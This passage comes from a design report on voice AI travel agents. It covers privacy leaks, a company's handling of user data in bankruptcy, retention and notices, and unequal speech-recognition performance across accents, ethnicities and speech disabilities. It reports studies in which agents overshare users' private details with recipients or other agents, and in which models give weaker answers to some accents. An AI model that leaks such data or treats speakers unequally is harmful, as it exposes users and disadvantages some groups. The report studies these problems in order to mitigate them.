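These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The comparisons between kinds of information are more useful than the totals.

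Simple instructions can reduce leaks. Goel and Gurevych (2026) ran a similar stress test in *Capable but Careless*, in which 15 agents leaked in 68% of scenarios on average. One agent, asked to send a colleague the remaining items on a to-do list, sent all 12, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry cleaner. The researchers then told three models to name the recipient and what was appropriate for that recipient before writing anything. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the runs in which the model attempted the task. The share of messages that contained everything the recipient needed also rose, from 63% to 86%.

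A separate filter that removed private details from finished drafts did much worse, because it had no information about what the task required. With the filter, only 22.5% of messages contained everything they should. *CI-Work* (2026) found that workplace agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. Goel and Gurevych's result suggests that agents can sometimes pass on more of what is needed while leaking less.

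A leak rate of 16% would still be too high for messages that the traveller never sees. For routine messages, the company could use a fixed template with spaces for the traveller's name, booking number and new arrival time. The model would then have nowhere to put the clinic appointment. The traveller should see any message that doesn't fit the template before the agent sends it.

### When the company changes hands

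Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell all or nearly all of its assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the assets included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and other metadata.

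The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's plan to sell users' chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They pointed to a line in the company's privacy policy that says "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). They also argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the purchase contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

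The company disputes the description. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, it says that the winning bidder will keep running the service and is not a data buyer. User data moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s are not transferred. The court has not yet approved the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

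Many users may prefer to have their chats transferred to another company rather than lose them. But someone who had confided in a "therapist" character would hardly have expected such a transfer from the line about not selling personal information. The company can also exclude minors only if it knows which users are under 18.

The company behind an AI travel agent could hold years of trips, calendar entries and passport details. Its privacy notice should state what would happen to this data if the company or its assets were sold, next to any promise not to sell data. The notice should not promise more than the company can deliver, because a bankruptcy court may decide what happens to the assets. Deleting data early protects users better, since a buyer can't receive data the company no longer has.

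### Records that help and expose the traveller

Deleting data early conflicts with much of what makes an agent transparent. Xu and colleagues want voice agents to keep a trace linking what the person said to what happened as a result. The traveller would need such a trace to show that the agent had booked the wrong flight. But Xu and colleagues also note that memory kept between sessions raises privacy concerns. A trace can hold much more than a memory of preferences, possibly including the full text of every email the agent opened, with other people's names and details.

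Copies of a user's information also spread between agents. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) cites AgentLeak, a study of how private information leaks through agents' internal messages and shared memory. If one agent searches for flights and another writes to the hotel, the user's clinic appointment can reach the second agent even though that agent needs only an arrival time.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the trace for different periods:

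| Part of the trace | When to delete it | What the traveller loses |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the request | A week after the trip | Proof of whether they said "fifth" or "fifteenth" |
| Text of emails and calendar entries | When the task ends, keeping a link to the original | A copy, if they later delete the original |
| Request in words, approvals, payments and messages sent | After any refund or complaint is settled | Evidence for a later dispute |

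These periods are suggestions, and each has drawbacks. A traveller disputing a $200 charge should be able to keep the audio longer. When a traveller asks the company to delete a trip, the company should also delete the transcripts and any copies in the trace, and tell the traveller what it has to keep, such as payment records.

Speech creates another conflict, because strangers can overhear an honest explanation. If the phone is on loudspeaker and the traveller asks why the agent prefers tonight's flight, the agent should not answer:

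> "Because you have a clinic appointment at half past ten tomorrow."

It could say instead:

> "The morning flight clashes with something in your calendar. I've put the details on your phone."

The traveller still learns the real reason without the people in the queue learning much. Earphones solve most of this problem, but the agent can't always tell who else is listening. A sensible but untested default is for the agent to say private details aloud only if the traveller asks for them. If the traveller can't read a screen, the agent should offer to say the details once the traveller is somewhere private.

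### Do privacy explanations improve understanding?

Seymour and Such surveyed 1,290 voice assistant owners in the UK. Each read one of 24 descriptions of a fictional assistant. All 24 explained how the assistant worked, and most added information about privacy, security, reliability or a combination of these. The privacy information was fairly frank. It explained, for instance, that the company stored recordings on its servers and used them to improve speech recognition.

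Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations eased people's privacy concerns, while reliability explanations made people worry more about whether the assistant would work. People who read the added privacy information rated a privacy breach about 0.7 points less likely, on a seven-point scale, than people who read the reliability information. But the study reports no significant difference between people who read the privacy information and those who read only the basic description. The gap could therefore be partly due to the reliability information alarming people.

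The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants also explained the assistant in their own words, after a chance to reread the description. In the 400 explanations the researchers analysed, most people described wake words, and many mentioned recording. Nobody mentioned that add-ons from other companies might collect data without permission, although a sixth of the participants had read about it. People may mainly have repeated what they already knew. Seymour and Such suggest that privacy explanations alone may not increase understanding.

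Reducing users' concern is a poor goal for the same reason that increasing their trust is. A reassuring notice does harm if it leaves the traveller wrongly believing that the recording never leaves the phone. A better test would check whether people know who can hear the recording, what the hotel will learn and what the company will still hold in a month.

Seymour and Such recommend giving users short, specific explanations at the moment of use, along with a real choice. They cite earlier research in which people felt trapped when they learned about a privacy problem but could do nothing about it.

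### A notice for the flight agent

The notice below is an untested example. The company would have to fill in its own practices and make sure its software follows them.

| On the screen | Wording |
|---|---|
| Microphone | "On from the first tone until you hear two beeps. It may pick up people near you." |
| Recording | "Goes to our servers. We delete the audio a week after your trip. Staff listen only if you report a problem and agree." |
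| Your accounts | "For this booking, I'll read emails from your airline and hotel, and your calendar for the days you're away." |
| Sharing | "The airline gets your name, date of birth and payment details. The hotel gets your name, booking number and new arrival time." |
| Memory | "I'll remember a preference, such as 'no flights before seven', only if you say yes. We keep a record of your booking until any refund or complaint is settled." |
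| If our company is sold | "The new owner could receive any data we still hold. You can delete your data now or after the trip." |

Buttons such as "Don't read my calendar" and "Delete this trip's data" should appear below the table. If the traveller turns off calendar access, the agent should explain that it can still book a flight but can't check for clashes.

The spoken version has room for less:

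> "The microphone stays on until you hear two beeps, and it may pick up people near you. The recording goes to our servers, and we delete it a week after your trip. To rebook, I'll check your airline and hotel emails and your calendar. The hotel will get your name, booking number and new arrival time, but nothing from your calendar. The full list is on your phone."

This takes just under half a minute to say, which is a long time for someone whose flight has just been cancelled. The agent should say it the first time the traveller uses the voice feature, and after that mention only what has changed, such as a new account it wants to read. It should still play the two beeps every time.

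A worse version is shorter and friendlier:

> "Your privacy matters to us! We only share your information with trusted partners to give you the best experience."

The traveller can't tell from this whether the microphone is still on, who the partners are or whether the hotel will hear about the clinic.

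## Finding and disclosing unequal performance across speakers

A claim such as "93% of spoken bookings are right" can be true on average but badly wrong for some of the people who read it. Suppose an agent gets 5% of bookings wrong for nine-tenths of its users and 25% wrong for the other tenth. Its overall error rate is (0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 25%) = 7%. A traveller in the smaller group who relies on the published figure expects one mistake in about 14 bookings but gets one in four.

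### How one wrong word changes a booking

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. Researchers compare its transcript with a careful human one and count the words the recogniser substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I). The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words spoken.

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Two groups of speakers can have equal word error rates but suffer unequal harm if one group's errors fall more often on dates and names. If a traveller says "Bring me back on the fifteenth" and the recogniser produces "Bring me back on a fifteenth", it has got one of the six words wrong, an error rate of 17%. If it produces "Bring me back on the fifth", the error rate is the same, but the traveller may end up with a ticket for the wrong day.

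*Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives an example in which "upper right canine" became "upper left canine". The sentence still makes sense, so a reader has little reason to suspect an error.

### Recognition gaps by ethnicity

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems, now long out of date, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was wider for unusable transcripts. If an error rate above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

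Many newer recognisers use a large language model to turn sound into text. These models learn mainly from standard written English, so they might "correct" other ways of speaking. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with nine openly available recognisers and about 43,000 recordings. One recogniser had no language model, three were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which learns language patterns from transcripts of speech, and five contained a full language model trained on text. For the comparison by ethnicity, US speakers all read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the gaps.

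The table shows word error rates for five of the nine recognisers and four of the seven ethnic groups. The last column covers all seven groups.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Worst group ÷ best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 1.58 |
| Whisper, largest version | 9.4% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (full language model) | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.03 |
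| Canary-Qwen-2.5B (full language model) | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-8B (full language model) | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 2.28 |

All nine recognisers had their highest error rate on Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that full language models did not widen racial gaps, because the ratio in the last column ranged from 2.28 to 3.68 for the five recognisers with a full language model and from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper.

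That conclusion depends on which groups are compared. Whisper made fewer errors for Asian speakers than for any other group. The ratio of Black speakers' error rate to white speakers' is 1.1 with the largest version of Whisper and 3.0 with Qwen3. But Qwen3 also made the fewest errors for Black speakers of any recogniser, so a Black traveller would probably be better off with it despite the wider gap. Wav2Vec2 has the most equal ratio only because its error rate is high for every group. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

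### Accents and invented text

The same benchmark compared accents, using a collection of sentences that volunteers had read aloud.

| Recogniser | US | Canadian | English (England) | Indian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, small version | 11.5% | 6.3% | 13.1% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Whisper, medium version | 8.8% | 4.2% | 9.4% | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Whisper, largest version | 7.5% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
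| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.8% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 10.6% | 4.3% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 16.1% |

The largest Whisper model did worse on Indian accents than the small one because it added words nobody said. These insertions made up half of its errors on those 511 recordings. Most were repeated phrases or filler, but about 9% changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The five recognisers with a full language model inserted far fewer words. Invented text is especially risky for an agent because it can look like a normal request.

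Noise and silence can change the gaps in error rate between accents. When the researchers added background noise, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. When they inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording, the small Whisper model's error rate for African accents roughly quadrupled. A traveller who stops mid-sentence to check a date produces a similar silence.

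These gaps are less certain than they appear in the tables. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one recogniser six times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The error rate for Black speakers differed by up to 4.7 percentage points between runs, although the rate on a standard test differed by only 0.04. They estimate that two recognisers' ratios for ethnicity should differ by more than 0.77 before the difference is meaningful. The ratios for Whisper (3.13) and Qwen3 (3.03) differ by only 0.10. The threshold comes from one type of recogniser, so it is only a rough guide.

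They also report that only 5 of the 36 comparisons of recognisers by accent in the April benchmark were statistically clear. One accent group had just 51 recordings. The ranking of recognisers by accent is therefore weak evidence, but readers can see the invented words in the transcripts.

### Pronunciation and grammar

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also reports gaps, in 2022 tests of commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM. Sixteen people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four ethnic groups, read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today". Average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers.

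IBM's error rate was 21% for both white and African American speakers, although the paper describes the gaps as consistent across systems. Error rates also depended heavily on the system. Amazon's was 13% for ChicanX speakers, lower than Google's 16% for white speakers.

Scott and colleagues mainly blame differences in pronunciation, such as vowels that led a system to write "cot" for "caught". They counted very few of these errors, often five or six per group. Koenecke and colleagues also blame how the systems handle sound, because the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases.

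Grammar also affects error rates. African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor", an example from Koenecke's recordings. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English (2026)* tested five recognisers on ordinary conversation and found that all made more errors when speakers left out the verb. A test in which everyone reads the same standard sentences can't detect this, so the April benchmark may understate the gap Black speakers face in conversation.

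### Stuttering, aphasia and slurred speech

*Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* reports that Whisper had a word error rate of 24.65% on recordings of people who stutter. It compares this with an average of 12.8% across ordinary collections of speech, although the recordings differed in other ways too. For people with moderate aphasia, a language impairment often caused by a stroke, *AI-assisted assessment and treatment of aphasia* cites error rates of 37% for individual speech sounds and 38% for syllables. Those figures don't count words, so they aren't comparable with the word error rates above.

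Accuracy also varies widely among speakers in the same group. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* describes a small pilot with stroke patients who had slurred speech. Whisper recognized one patient's speech better than most untrained listeners did, but did worse than every listener on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, which may have made Whisper look better by comparison.

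Word error rates miss some failures, because a system can fail people even if it would have recognised every word they said. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that treats a pause as the end of a turn will cut off people who pause mid-sentence.

*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies in which recognisers made up text more often for people who stutter or have aphasia, and some of that text was threatening or violent. In other research it cites, people with aphasia preferred a clean transcript, while people who stutter wanted more control over whether it kept their repetitions. An agent can ignore the repetitions when it works out a travel date and still let the user choose whether the screen shows them.

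### Different answers to the same words

Some newer voice agents feed speech directly to a model instead of transcribing it first. The model can then respond to a person's accent or pitch as well as their words. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used cloned voices to ask three models the same 40 questions in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each. The questions covered situations such as asking for a refund or a pay rise. A separate language model then rated the 2,880 answers without information on which voice had asked each question.

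Average helpfulness did not differ significantly between accents. In direct comparisons, though, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142, more losses than chance would explain. Eighteen people who compared answers also found those given to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than those given to US voices. The tone stayed polite throughout, and weak answers were mostly short and generic, which a user would struggle to notice without seeing another user's answer. Two of the three models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so a speech recognition test would not have revealed the problem.

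Each combination of accent and gender used only one voice, so the results may partly reflect those particular voices. Two of the three models produced all but four of the 879 low-rated answers. The direction of the bias also depends on the measure. Using the same cloned voices, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, found that one model's answers to Eastern European women were shorter than its answers to Eastern European men but matched the question more closely.

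*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on recordings of men and women saying the same things. The models had to choose a word to describe the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or choose one of two jobs for the speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest stereotypes. Its odds of choosing the stereotypically male job were about 1.9 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's. When it received a transcript with a male or female name attached instead of a recording, the figure was about 1.3. Three models showed no significant bias.

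People don't use a travel agent to guess their jobs, so this result doesn't show that women get worse flights. A company could test whether they do by making the same booking request in many voices and comparing the fares, warnings and number of options the agent gives.

### Who does the extra work

When an agent mishears, the user usually has to notice and correct the error. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-served dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson about what they do when speech recognition fails.

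| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 83% |
| Stop using the technology | 50% |
| Imitate the voice assistant's way of speaking | 27% |
| Ask another person to do it | 22% |

One person described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Some people blamed themselves even though they knew the technology wasn't designed for them. An earlier paper, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered".

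Liang and Wassink surveyed volunteers and had no comparison group, so the percentages can't show how much more work these speakers do than others. A higher error rate still means more corrections for the same booking. Reading a date back to the traveller prevents tickets for the wrong date, but it takes the most time for the people the agent mishears most.

There is little evidence on who benefits from explanations. A non-technical interviewee in Pu and colleagues' study gave up on traces, but a single case is limited evidence about the effect of technical knowledge. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that commercial speech recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews, but this doesn't show whether explanations help those speakers. Even research on voices often leaves second-language speakers out. The user study in *From Seeing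 it to Experiencing it* recruited only people whose first language was English, and Holtermann's team restricted a related survey to native speakers.

Experiments on progress reports, confidence displays and approval requests have rarely reported results for blind or deaf users. Designers can predict some problems without an experiment. A deaf traveller won't hear the two beeps that mean the microphone is off. A blind traveller can't use a fare table unless a screen reader can read it in a sensible order. Someone using a second language may prefer a written payment request, which they can reread, to one that takes 20 seconds to hear. Designers still need to test the alternatives with the people who would use them, because a version that is technically accessible may be slow or confusing.

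### Testing for gaps and telling users

The steps below draw on these studies, but nobody has tested them as a procedure.

1. **Choose the groups with the people affected.** Include accents, dialects, second-language speakers and people with speech disabilities, and ask which failures matter to them. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 70 adults who stutter and speech therapists and found that research priorities often differed from their needs.
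2. **Let people use their own words in realistic places.** Reading aloud hides differences in grammar. *Cripping AI (2026)* adds that stuttering varies with the listener, the purpose and the setting, so a session with a stranger in a laboratory may not be typical.
3. **Measure the booking as well as the words.** Count how often the wrong date, flight or price reaches the payment request, how many times people repeat themselves, and how many give up. Include blind and deaf users, who may fail at a step that has nothing to do with speech recognition.
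4. **Report each group's results with the number of speakers and bookings.** Suppose the agent fails on 5% of bookings in one group and 10% in another. With 100 bookings per group, the true gap could plausibly be anything from 2 points in the opposite direction to 12 points. With 1,000 per group, the range narrows to about 3 to 7 points, provided the bookings come from many different speakers.
5. **Repeat the test whenever the model changes.** An update can improve the average and make one group's results worse, as the largest Whisper did for Indian accents.
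6. **Tell every user about known weaknesses.** The agent then doesn't have to guess whom the warning concerns.
7. **Offer another channel from the start.** A traveller should be able to type a date, tap it on a calendar or reach a person, without having to fail first or repeat the rest of the request.

A first-time user could hear:

> "I sometimes mishear dates. In our tests, this happened more often with some accents and with people who stutter. That's a fault in my speech recognition. I'll say the weekday with every date, and you can type or tap the date whenever you like."

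The company's website can name the accents and give the figures. The spoken version mentions the groups only once and explains what the traveller can do. Hearing it could still discourage some people from using speech, so the company should check whether they switch to typing and whether fewer wrong dates get through.

A worse version blames the user:

> "For best results, please speak clearly and avoid a strong accent."

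Replies after a failure can do the same. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, participants heard an AI ask a speaker to repeat an accented but understandable question in English. One participant called this "very rude" and suggested that the AI say what it thought it had heard and ask for clarification.

### Adapting without guessing a speaker's group

A company could try to detect a user's accent or stutter and switch to a recogniser trained on similar speech. This might reduce errors, but it means inferring someone's ethnicity or disability from their voice. In Holtermann's survey of 1,000 people in the United States, 44% said they would avoid a voice system that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its responses. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%). The question didn't cover using such inferences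 to reduce recognition errors, which people might accept more readily.

The inference can also be wrong. When Bokkahalli Satish's team asked the three models in *The Voice Behind the Words* to name a speaker's accent, the models were right 19% of the time, barely better than the 17% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered "US English". A purpose-built detector might do better, but a traveller it misclassified could get a worse recogniser and not know why.

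Several alternatives don't require the agent to guess:

- **Settings that anyone can choose.** "Wait longer before replying" helps people who stutter, people using a second language and people checking a calendar. Nobody has to say why they want it.
- **The same safeguard for everyone.** Saying the weekday with the date protects a traveller whether or not the company has studied their accent.
- **Learning from one person's corrections, with permission.** The agent can remember how a traveller says a place name without assigning the traveller to a group. Teleki and colleagues warn that personalisation becomes surveillance if users don't control the model and its data, so they should be able to inspect and delete what it has learned.
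- **Paid volunteers for testing.** A company needs to know which group each test speaker belongs to, but the volunteers can state this themselves, and the company can keep it separate from customer accounts. About three-quarters of the people in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to provide voice samples.

If a model responds differently to different voices, a company could transcribe the request first and give the model only the text. This removes accent and pitch, but not dialect grammar. It also loses the speaker's emphasis and makes the agent depend on the speech recogniser again. Holtermann and colleagues tried lowering the pitch of high voices before giving the recordings to the models. The models then chose stereotypically female adjectives about as often as they did for naturally low voices. The researchers did not test whether the change made the models worse at other tasks,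 such as recognising "fifteenth" correctly.
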